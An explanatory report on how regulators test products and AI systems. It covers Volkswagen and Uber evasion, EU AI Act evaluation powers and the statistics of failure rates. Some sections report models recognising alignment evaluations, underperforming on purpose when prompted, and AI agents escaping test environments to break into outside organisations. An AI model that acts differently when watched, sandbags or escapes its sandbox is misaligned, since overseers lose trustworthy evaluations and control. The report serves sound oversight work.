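The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the tests that exposed Volkswagen. It wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions, so it paid for tests of diesels sold in the United States, according to a timeline from the Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines, and Emissions (2019), the West Virginia University group that did the work. The researchers were not looking for a cheat. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the award for the work was about $69,000.

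In spring 2013 the group fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five routes in California, which included motorways, city streets and hills. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these emissions of nitrogen oxides, the pollutants at issue:

| Car | On the road, compared with the federal limit | In California's laboratory |
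|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times | Below the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times | Below the limit |
| C | At or below it, except about 10 times on hills | Not tested |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens. Both passed in the laboratory, so a broken exhaust system probably didn't cause their high readings on the road. Car C met the limit on most routes, which suggests that neither the instruments nor ordinary driving caused them either. The laboratory test included a cold start, which normally raises emissions, while the road tests began with warm engines. That difference should have lowered the road readings relative to the laboratory ones.

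Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars. This was sensible, because many diesels pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. Zemo's *On-road NOx emissions exceed Euro 6 limits by 7 times* (2017) reports an ICCT finding that modern diesels in Europe emitted, on average, about seven times the European NOx limit on the road.

A high reading also does not prove that a car has a "defeat device" in the legal sense. The American rules, as the Department of Justice summarised them in Volkswagen's plea agreement, define this as a design feature that weakens the emission controls in normal driving without an accepted justification, such as protecting the engine from damage. The ICCT later set thresholds above which it considered a prohibited device likely or almost certain. Those thresholds are a reasonable way to choose which cars to investigate, but concluding from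 them that a car has a prohibited device is still an inference.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator investigated further and demanded an explanation. The proof came on 3 September 2015, when Volkswagen's engineers admitted to California that the cars contained a defeat device. The regulators had a lot of leverage because a carmaker cannot sell a model in the United States without an EPA certificate. The agencies' announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* (California Air Resources Board), covered about 482,000 cars and alleged emissions of up to 40 times the limit.

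In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*. It also agreed that the government's statement of facts was true, so no court had to decide whether the road tests would have been enough to prove the case without that admission.

Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that the standard test had failed to catch Volkswagen's software for seven years. On 25 September 2015, Bunker (2015) told carmakers in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* to expect additional tests under conditions that might "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use". He did not say what the tests would be.

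California used unfamiliar driving patterns too. Less than six weeks later, the California Air Resources Board's *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc. (VW) 2016 Test Group* (2015) reported that these patterns had revealed the same behaviour in an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with larger, 3-litre engines. The Touareg had also failed a standard test, so the standard test was still of some use. California estimated that about 1,600 cars in the state could be affected. According to the board's *Statement from CARB on defeat devices on 3-liter VW, Audi diesel engines*, Volkswagen then told the regulators that the problem extended to all its 3-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2016. The new tests had found the problem in a few models, but the regulators again learned its full extent from the company.

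### Uber and the Portland inspectors

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without permits. On the evening of 5 December, a city inspector went to a concert hall and booked four rides within half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) quotes the sworn statement the city filed in court about the incident.

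Four cancellations in a row are suspicious, but drivers cancel for ordinary reasons, and something about that place or evening could have affected all four. The inspector could have brought a colleague whose phone and account were not linked to the city. If the colleague had repeatedly got rides from the same spot while the inspector could not, the city would have had good evidence that the account made the difference.

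Willamette Week (2017) reported that Portland inspectors knew in 2014 that Uber was evading them, but did not know how. They found out in March 2017, when the *New York Times* revealed that Uber used a software tool called Greyball to do it. The city then opened an inquiry.

Uber admitted tagging 17 accounts, 16 of which it identified as belonging to city inspectors. Between 5 and 19 December 2014, it denied 29 ride requests from those accounts. The Portland Mercury noted that 26 of the 29 came from a single account, so the city's undercover work had depended almost entirely on one identity.

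Because these figures are Uber's own admissions, they are strong evidence of what it did but weaker evidence that it did nothing else. The company refused to hand over the software or its instructions for using it, according to Willamette Week's *Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software* (2017), and one city commissioner had called for a subpoena. Portland ended the inquiry that September without a fine, according to Fortune's *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017).

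The city also wanted to know whether the evasion had continued after Uber received a permit in April 2015. By then, inspectors in most of the city were ordering cars through the app, which gave Uber a chance to choose the driver. At the airport they walked up to cars waiting in a holding area, so Uber could not choose which drivers they checked. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to known inspectors, those drivers should have failed fewer checks than the ones at the airport.

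The city found no marked difference in failures, or in the drivers' ages and length of service. The comparison was clever because it did not require access to Uber's software, but it might not have revealed other kinds of special treatment, such as longer waits. If the airport attracted better drivers, that could also have hidden a difference. The Portland Bureau of Transportation acknowledged that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative".

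The bureau also surveyed 60 other agencies, and 17 replied. Seven had suspected that a ride company was using software to obstruct them, and four said they had evidence. Agencies that suspected this were probably more likely to reply, so four in 17 is not a reliable estimate of how common the practice was.

### Models that remark on being tested

An AI company could treat known investigators differently, as Uber did. But a language model may also answer differently because a prompt resembles a test, even if nobody at the company planned it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor". It reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. These evaluations test whether a model acts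 as its developers intend, for example when it has an opportunity to break a rule.

The 96 per cent measures how often the model considered this possibility, not how often its behaviour changed. A model can write "this may be a test" and then do exactly what it would have done otherwise. To show a change, a tester has to give the model the same task with and without the signs of a test and compare what it does.

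Comparing the runs with and without a remark would be much less informative. If 96 per cent of runs contained a remark, only four in every hundred would lack one, and those four might have involved more realistic scenarios or easier tasks. Even in runs without a remark, signs of a test could have affected the answer. A mystery shopper may not see such remarks, since consumer apps often show only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it.

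There is some evidence that models can perform differently under test. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, models could sometimes underperform strategically when testers prompted them to, but AISI had not yet found them attempting this spontaneously. That finding is a year old, and models have advanced a lot since. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit. Expert opinion gives agencies a reason to look for the problem, but it does not prove that a particular chatbot has it.

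An ordinary consumer chat may look less like a test than a laboratory evaluation does. Evaluators often invent an unusual combination of a company, a job for the model and a temptation to misbehave, while a badly typed question about a rash resembles many messages from real customers. Testing through the app, as an undercover investigator does, may therefore reduce the problem, but it may not eliminate it.

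Agencies can easily lose this advantage. Few voters would send a chatbot a long list of policy answers like the Dutch authority's profiles, and the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring study usually identified the request as a fairness test when asked. A script should start from the way customers write. UK AISI did this for RealityTest, a June 2026 benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It based the questions on how real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech.

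### Checks for different behaviour

The simplest precaution is to test from ordinary accounts and devices. Pennsylvania's investigator used his state email address, which would have made him easy to recognise if Character.AI had wanted to treat officials differently. An agency could run the same script at the same time from official accounts and from accounts with no visible link to it. If the official accounts consistently get safer answers, the agency can ask the company to explain why. Matching answers would not show that ordinary customers get the same ones, because the company may be recognising the script, or both sets of accounts may differ from a long-standing customer's.

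Varying the script addresses part of that problem. Suppose an agency has a list of published safety questions and writes new versions that ask for the same things in different words. It runs each set 200 times from each kind of account and counts the dangerous answers:

| | Published questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Official accounts | 4 | 30 |
| Ordinary accounts | 5 | 31 |

Here only the wording of the questions makes a real difference, not the account. The company may have blocked the published questions, the model may have encountered them in training, or the new versions may just be harder. To check whether they are harder, the agency could put both sets to other companies' chatbots, much as the Barclay experiments included other brands. If those chatbots do equally well on both sets, it is less likely that the new versions are harder. This check cannot rule out that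 the model recognises safety questions however they are worded, because such a model would still pass both sets.

Comparing test results with the company's logs can show whether customers got worse answers than testers. If 1 per cent of the agency's runs produced dangerous medical advice, but 6 per cent of customers' conversations on the same subjects did, the test understated the risk to customers. The product may have treated customers differently, or they may have had longer conversations and asked harder questions. The agency would have to match the conversations by subject and length before it blamed the company.

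The company also controls the logs. The City of Portland auditor found in 2016 that the transportation bureau had not verified the ride data companies gave it, and that officials said they trusted the figures. An agency with undercover accounts can check the logs by demanding them for a certain period, without revealing which accounts were its own, and looking for its own conversations. If some are missing or altered, the records are unreliable. If all are there, the logs are probably fairly complete for accounts like those, but the company could still have left out others. The agency should also ask for any labels the company has attached to accounts, because Portland learned about the 17 from that kind of record.

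An agency can also compare announced and unannounced tests. It would run a test script without warning, repeat it during an announced inspection, and repeat it again without warning some weeks later. If dangerous answers became rare only during the announced period, the company may have tightened its filters for the inspection. If they stayed rare afterwards, it may have fixed the fault. A routine update could produce either pattern by coincidence, so the agency would need the dates of all changes to the product. If the company can recognise the agency's testers even when they give no warning, the results might not differ at all.

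Ofcom may be able to make this kind of comparison, since it announced its Grok audit in advance but planned to use untraceable accounts for some of its later research. It would need to ask the same questions both times and have X's record of changes to Grok in the months between.

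## The European Union's legal right to test AI systems

Ofcom can open accounts that nobody can trace to it, but its testers see only what a customer sees. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to let it test one of the most widely used AI models directly, with as much access as the company's own engineers have. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission is not known to have used it yet.

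The Act treats models and finished products differently. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, which are products with a sensitive use, such as ranking job applicants.

### Asking for information

The Commission's first formal step is usually a request for information. Article 91 lets it ask a model's provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, for the technical documents the Act requires the company to keep and for anything else it needs to judge whether the company is obeying the Act. This probably covers logs, although a demand for users' chats would raise the same privacy objections as in the *New York Times* case.

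The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. A company may answer through its lawyers, but it remains responsible if they give incomplete or misleading information.

The AI Office can hold talks with the company before sending a request. In its guidance on the start of enforcement, the European Commission called these talks "a first tool of choice" and said it may use its formal powers if talks are not enough.

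### Testing the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether a company is complying, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It does not have to request information before investigating these risks. In both cases, it must consult the European AI Board, where the member states are represented.

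The Commission may then request access to the model through its API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which came into force on 10 August 2026, lists what this can include:

- the source code;
- the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its answers;
- the computers that host the model;
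- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs.

Several of these rules address problems that outside testers have had. Test scripts run slowly through a chat app, but the Commission can specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of its tests, as far as the evaluation requires. A company that could read the prompts might block them or train the model to pass. With logging off, the Commission would have the only full record of the tests, so it would need to save every run in case the company disputed the results.

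The Commission cannot test in secret this way, because its request to the company must state the purpose of the evaluation. An Article 92 evaluation also examines the model rather than the app, so, like other API tests, it may not show what customers see.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert in writing. The Commission can choose experts from the 60-member scientific panel, whose appointment it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). People who know how to test AI models have often worked with the companies that make them, so the independence rule may exclude some of the best candidates.

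### What happens if a company refuses

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

A company can incur this fine for refusing access even if its model is safe, as Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The same article reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. The Commission could not then fine a company for refusing.

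Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It must also supply the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file under confidentiality terms, except for the Commission's internal documents. The regulation does not specify whether internal documents include raw test transcripts, which a company contesting a failure rate would want.

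The Commission seems to have the power to take a model off the market, though lawyers disagree. Under its guidance, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that ignores such a request can be fined. The implementing regulation goes further and allows an urgent order that keeps a model off the market, based on an initial finding of a breach. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry nevertheless told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the Commission cannot take a model off the market and that its strongest power is the fine. He also made the fair practical objection that a restriction might not matter if people could still reach the model on the internet.

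### High-risk systems and the new timetable

Article 74 gives national authorities "full access" to the documentation of a high-risk system and to the datasets its provider used to train, validate and test it. An authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has already tried tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Article 21 also gives authorities access to the system's automatic logs, as far as the provider controls them.

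These powers will have little effect for a while, because a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and influencing elections were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amending law did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models.

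Some rules for finished products already apply. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* lists the bans on certain practices and most of the transparency duties among the provisions that authorities have been able to enforce since August 2026. One of those duties is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A mystery shopper could record a breach of this duty in a single conversation.

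The amending law also revised Article 75 so that the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose maker also made the underlying model, and those that form part of a very large online platform. ChatGPT falls into the first group, and Grok on X seems to fall into both. The Dutch authorities would still have supervised Keus.nl, the voting site that ran on Claude, because Anthropic made the model but not the site.

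### Does access to datasets let an authority test the system?

A right to see datasets is much narrower than a right to test. Suppose an authority suspects that a hiring tool marks down applicants with Turkish names. The training data could show that past recruiters rejected such applicants more often, but not whether the tool itself gives a lower score because of the name. To find that out, the authority has to submit two CVs that are identical except for the name.

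Article 74 mentions access through an API as a way to reach the documents and datasets, whereas Article 92 mentions access to the model. The amending law supports this narrow reading of Article 74. The new Article 75a gives the AI Office all the ordinary powers of a market-surveillance authority (a body that checks products on sale) and, "in addition", the power to order companies to provide access to their AI systems. The addition would be unnecessary if the ordinary powers already included such orders.

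The argument is therefore right about the dataset clause, but that clause does not rule out all testing by national authorities. It applies "without prejudice" to Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, and Article 74 of the AI Act treats AI systems as products under that law. Article 14(4)(j) of that law lets authorities acquire samples of a product, inspect them and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 of the AI Act adds that they may do this remotely. Inspecting a sample of an online AI system seems to require sending it questions.

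This leaves a gap for products that an authority cannot buy. A company may sell its hiring software only to large employers, after a sales meeting and months of configuration. Even a copy of the software would lack a particular employer's settings. The authority could ask the company for voluntary access, or argue that the source-code clause implies a power to run tests, since the clause refers to "testing or auditing procedures". But the clause mentions only tests based on the company's data and documents, so this argument is not strong.

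*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn something about a system without querying it. The method takes a set of past cases with the system's decisions and estimates which features best predict each decision. For the hiring tool, it might find that a Turkish name helps to predict rejection.

The method needs the tool's decisions, which the training data may not contain, so the authority would probably have to get them from the logs. The method would also be weaker than a matched-pair test because it would not hold the applicants' qualifications constant.

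### Buying under a false name

Two EU laws expressly allow investigators to hide who they are. Article 14(4)(j) of the product regulation lets authorities acquire samples "under a cover identity". Article 9(3)(d) of Regulation 2017/2394, on cooperation between consumer-protection authorities, lets those authorities make test purchases of goods or services, if necessary under a cover identity, to detect infringements and obtain evidence. It also lets them inspect, observe, study, take apart or test what they bought.

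The consumer regulation suits chatbots better in some respects. It covers services as well as goods, and the authority does not have to show that the product is high-risk. It also covers misleading advertising, so it comes closest to the FTC's work on deception. An authority could subscribe to an AI tutor advertised as safe for children, use it for a month while posing as a family, and compare the results with the advert. The regulation mainly covers infringements that affect consumers in more than one EU country, as infringements by online services often will.

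Anyone can open a free chatbot account, so an investigator may not need a special power to gain access. The power is more useful if the company later complains that the investigator breached its terms of service by using a false name, because the authority can cite a law that allows it. Neither regulation sets a number of test runs or requires a script, so an authority with full legal power to make a test purchase can still produce weak evidence.

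### Mystery shopping on Temu

The Commission has already used mystery shopping against Temu, a large Chinese-owned online marketplace, although the products were mostly physical. It opened the case in October 2024 under the Digital Services Act, which it is also using to investigate Grok on X. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal products, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them.

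The Commission had shoppers buy products from Temu, then had the products checked against EU rules. In preliminary findings published in July 2025, it said that consumers were "very likely" to find non-compliant products on Temu, and gave baby toys and small electronics as examples. Its announcement did not include the number of products, the way the shoppers chose them or the share that failed.

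Those details matter because "very likely to find" can describe different marketplaces. If 5 per cent of listings were illegal and scattered at random, a customer who scrolled past 60 listings would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one illegal one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The phrase would also fit a marketplace where most of the toys were illegal. If the shoppers picked products that looked suspicious, the failure rate in their sample would be a poor guide to the rate among the other products.

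However, the Commission did not need an exact rate for its main charge, which was that Temu had assessed its risks badly, not that it had sold a particular toy. According to the Commission, Temu's risk assessment of October 2024 had relied on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. The purchases supported that charge by showing a problem that a careful assessment should have found.

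Temu replied that it would continue to cooperate fully with the Commission. The July 2025 findings were provisional, so the company still had the right to see the Commission's file and respond before any decision. If the final decision went against Temu, the Commission could fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission could use the same approach with AI models, since the makers of the most capable ones must also assess their risks. If a company reported that its model rarely helps with cyberattacks, an evaluation that found otherwise would cast doubt on both the model and the assessment. Chatbots are harder to use as evidence than physical goods, because an investigator can keep a toy and give it to Temu's own laboratory to test again, while a chatbot may have changed by the time the company replies.

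### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first big dispute over the new powers concerns AI agents that escaped their makers' tests. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations. Officials said in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies told the Commission before they told the public.

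By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, MLex reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

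The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So far, the only step it has publicly taken is to request information under Article 91.

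The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. The break-ins happened during tests, and OpenAI's models were unreleased. Without such an exemption, a company might have to meet the full requirements for every experiment it abandoned.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data. An unplanned escape does not fit that definition, even though Hugging Face is outside the laboratory. The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. If internal use does count, the exemption would not cover a model that a company's own staff already used for their work. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European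 Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument is more convincing for a model that was already on sale, because its maker had duties under the Act whether or not a particular test was exempt. The Commission therefore needs to know which model was involved in each incident and when it was released.

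A new test of the models would not help much with this, because the companies have admitted the break-ins. The Commission must determine what precautions the companies took in the summer, and the evidence for that is in their records. An evaluation could show whether a current model can escape from a similar environment. That would be more useful for deciding what the companies must do next.

### How American powers compare

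The FTC is examining the same two companies and has also asked about their safety incidents. It can probably use civil investigative demands to get much of what the Commission can request under Article 91, including internal test results. The FTC Act has no exemption for AI research, so the agency does not face the Commission's main legal problem. But it has to find deception or an unfair practice that harms consumers, and a break-in at another company during a test may be neither. If the AI Act applies, the Commission can instead rely on a specific duty to assess and reduce risks.

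If a company refuses a demand, the European Commission can fine it directly, whereas the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

American investigators have posed as customers without needing a specific legal provision, as the FTC's funeral-home visits show, but they have no equivalent of Article 92. An agency might obtain source code or weights as documents, but the general power to demand them does not clearly oblige a company to run its model for the agency's experts at the speed they require and with logging turned off.

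The nearest American equivalent may be a lawsuit like the *New York Times* case, in which some of the publishers' experts tested non-public OpenAI models. An American agency might get similar access, but probably only after it had found enough evidence from outside the company to sue.

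## How many runs it takes to prove a rate

The European Commission can make a company's model answer test questions as fast as an evaluation requires, but the AI Act doesn't specify how many questions to ask. The number needed depends on how rare the failure is and on whether the agency wants to confirm a claim or refute it. In a Texas case about medical software, for example, the company had advertised an error rate so low that confirming it would take hundreds of thousands of checks.

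### The error rate that Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company over its advertising. According to his office, at least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data, and the company had claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". Pieces used "hallucination" to mean an incorrect or misleading output. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the settlement document also lists a claimed "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent, which is the same number.

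Paxton's office found the figures "likely inaccurate" but did not publish an error rate of its own. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate in a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. It paid no penalty, but for five years it must disclose what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them.

That duty is useful because the meaning of an error rate depends on what is counted. In August 2023, after its software had written more than a million summaries, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%", a limit 100 times higher than the later "1 per 100,000". The product may have improved since, or the company may have changed how it counted. In 2023 it also said it was on track for less than one error per million summaries, so it was then counting by the summary.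 The later rate of "1 per 100,000" has no unit. If it referred to sentences, and a summary had 20 of them, it would allow a severe error in one summary out of 5,000.

Pieces also told The HIPAA Journal that the industry has no common scale for the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries, so a hospital reading the advert could not tell which errors the company considered too minor to count. The calculations below assume that Pieces meant summaries and that everyone agrees on what a severe error is.

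### Refuting the claim and confirming it

Suppose Texas had picked 1,000 summaries at random and doctors had found three severe errors. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding at least one error would be about 1 in 100, at least two would be 1 in 20,000, and at least three would be about 1 in 6 million. Three errors would therefore have been overwhelming evidence against the claim.

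Checking 1,000 summaries is realistic. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a study in which a clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written summary. At that speed, 1,000 summaries would take about 1,500 hours, or less than a year of one person's work.

Confirming the claim is much harder. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* summaries contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 300,000. Pieces would therefore need about 300,000 error-free summaries to be 95 per cent confident that its rate was below 1 in 100,000, and one clinician would need some 230 years to check them.

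If a product shows no failures in *n* runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An agency that runs 300 prompts and sees no failures can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

A truthful company could easily fail such a test. If Pieces made one severe error in every 200,000 summaries, half the rate it advertised, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of producing 300,000 without one. A single error would raise the required number of summaries to about 474,000.

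Fierce Healthcare reports that Pieces had announced a total of more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had plenty to check. It may have had a way to find errors without reading every summary, such as software that flags suspicious ones for doctors. But it would then have needed to know how many errors the software missed.

Under the FTC's substantiation rule, the advertiser is responsible for the expensive part of this work. An agency can ask to see the 300,000 checks, or whatever the company relied on instead, without running any checks itself.

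### What fifty runs can miss

The same arithmetic shows how likely a test is to find a fault. If a product fails at rate *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| True failure rate | Chance that 50 runs include a failure | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | about 300,000 |

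Fifty runs are enough to find a common fault, but they would miss a failure that occurs in 0.1 per cent of runs 19 times out of 20. At a million chats a day, about 1,000 would contain that failure. This is why Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect behaviour that developers never saw in testing to become prominent once the public uses a model.

### The margin around a measured rate

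When a test does find failures, the measured rate has a margin of error. Suppose a grader marks 60 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers as dangerous, a rate of 6 per cent. The usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval is

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

where *r* is the measured rate and *n* the number of runs. Here it gives 6 per cent plus or minus 1.5 points, or 4.5 to 7.5 per cent. If an agency repeated the whole test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. To halve the margin, it would need four times as many runs.

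The formula breaks down when failures are few. For three errors in 1,000 summaries, it puts the lower end of the range below zero, which is impossible. An exact method, known as Clopper-Pearson, gives a range of about 0.06 to 0.87 per cent. Texas would therefore know Pieces' true rate only to within a factor of 14, though even the bottom of the range is some 60 times the advertised figure. That is precise enough for an agency that only has to show that a claim is false, but one that wants to put a rate in its own press release should run a larger test.

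Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards body, recommends reporting such intervals and not generalizing beyond what the test covered, according to the trade news site Executive Gov.

### Fifty prompts, twenty times each

The formula assumes that the 1,000 runs are independent. They are not if the agency wrote 50 prompts and ran each one 20 times. In an extreme case, three of the prompts might produce a dangerous answer every time and the other 47 might never do so. The agency would count 60 failures in 1,000 runs, but it would have learned only that three of the 50 prompts fail.

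Statisticians measure this with the within-prompt correlation, which is 1 if runs of the same prompt always agree, as in that example, and 0 if knowing one run's result doesn't help to predict another's. With *m* runs of each prompt and a correlation of *c*, dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *c* gives the equivalent number of independent runs. For 20 runs of each prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 runs are worth about 95 independent ones. The interval around 6 per cent then widens from 4.5–7.5 per cent to about 1–11 per cent.

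*evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing the results of model tests, cites research showing that this correction can more than triple the margin of error. It also does so in the example above, where the margin grows by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10.5.

Running the same prompts more times adds little information. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million runs of each of the 50 prompts would provide no more information than 100 independent observations, while 1,000 different prompts, run once each, could provide as much as 1,000. Likewise, ten chats with each of 50 doctor characters on Character.AI would provide about as much information as 91 independent chats at that correlation, so Pennsylvania would learn more about the whole service by testing more characters than by having more chats with the same ones.

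An agency can avoid the correlation formula by calculating a failure rate for each prompt and treating the 50 rates as 50 observations. In hiring tests, counting discordant pairs also makes the formula unnecessary, because each pair of CVs counts once.

Small changes in wording can affect test results far more than chance does. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that were not meant to trick the models under test. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of answering it harmfully, but a 19 per cent chance when the request asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". That was the worst of the 25 versions, so it is not typical, but it shows that an agency learns little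 from a thousand runs of a single wording.

### When the grader is wrong

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. A grader with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity sounds good, but this is what happens if it flags 60 of 1,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
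|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Acceptable answers | 49 | 939 | 988 |

Only about 12 answers were dangerous, a true rate of 1.2 per cent instead of 6. Most of the flags are wrong because there were so many acceptable answers to misjudge. The general formula is

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here gives 0.01 ÷ 0.85.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the specificity were 96 per cent, the corrected rate would be 2.3 per cent, and if it were 94 per cent, the corrected rate would be zero. Measuring specificity that precisely takes a lot of checking. If experts reviewed 200 acceptable answers and found that the grader had wrongly flagged 10, its specificity could be anywhere from about 92 to 98 per cent, and the true failure rate could be from zero to 4.5 per cent.

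It is usually better to have people read all 60 flagged answers and a random sample of those that passed. Reading the flagged answers shows how many are real failures, and reading the sample shows whether the grader is missing many failures.

Even an excellent grader is not accurate enough to test a claim like Pieces'. A grader with 99.9 per cent specificity would wrongly flag about 100 of 100,000 good summaries, when the advertised rate allows less than one real error. Texas would have had the same problem with a smaller test, because a grader that wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of good summaries would find about three "errors" in 1,000 perfect ones. The earlier result that seemed overwhelming therefore depends on whether the doctors judged those three summaries correctly. Pieces would probably have disputed whether each one contained an error and whether the error was severe.

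### Publishing only the worst run

Almost any model will produce something alarming if a test runs long enough. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as writing a deceptive email to obtain people's banking details. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

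Both figures are accurate. But a press release saying that the model "gave harmful answers to 74 per cent of dangerous requests" would badly mislead readers if it left out that the testers had collected over three million answers. With that much testing, even a request with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance of counting towards the 74 per cent.

The number of tries matters little when an agency alleges only that a behavior occurred, but an agency that alleges a rate has to count every run, including those from scripts it abandoned.

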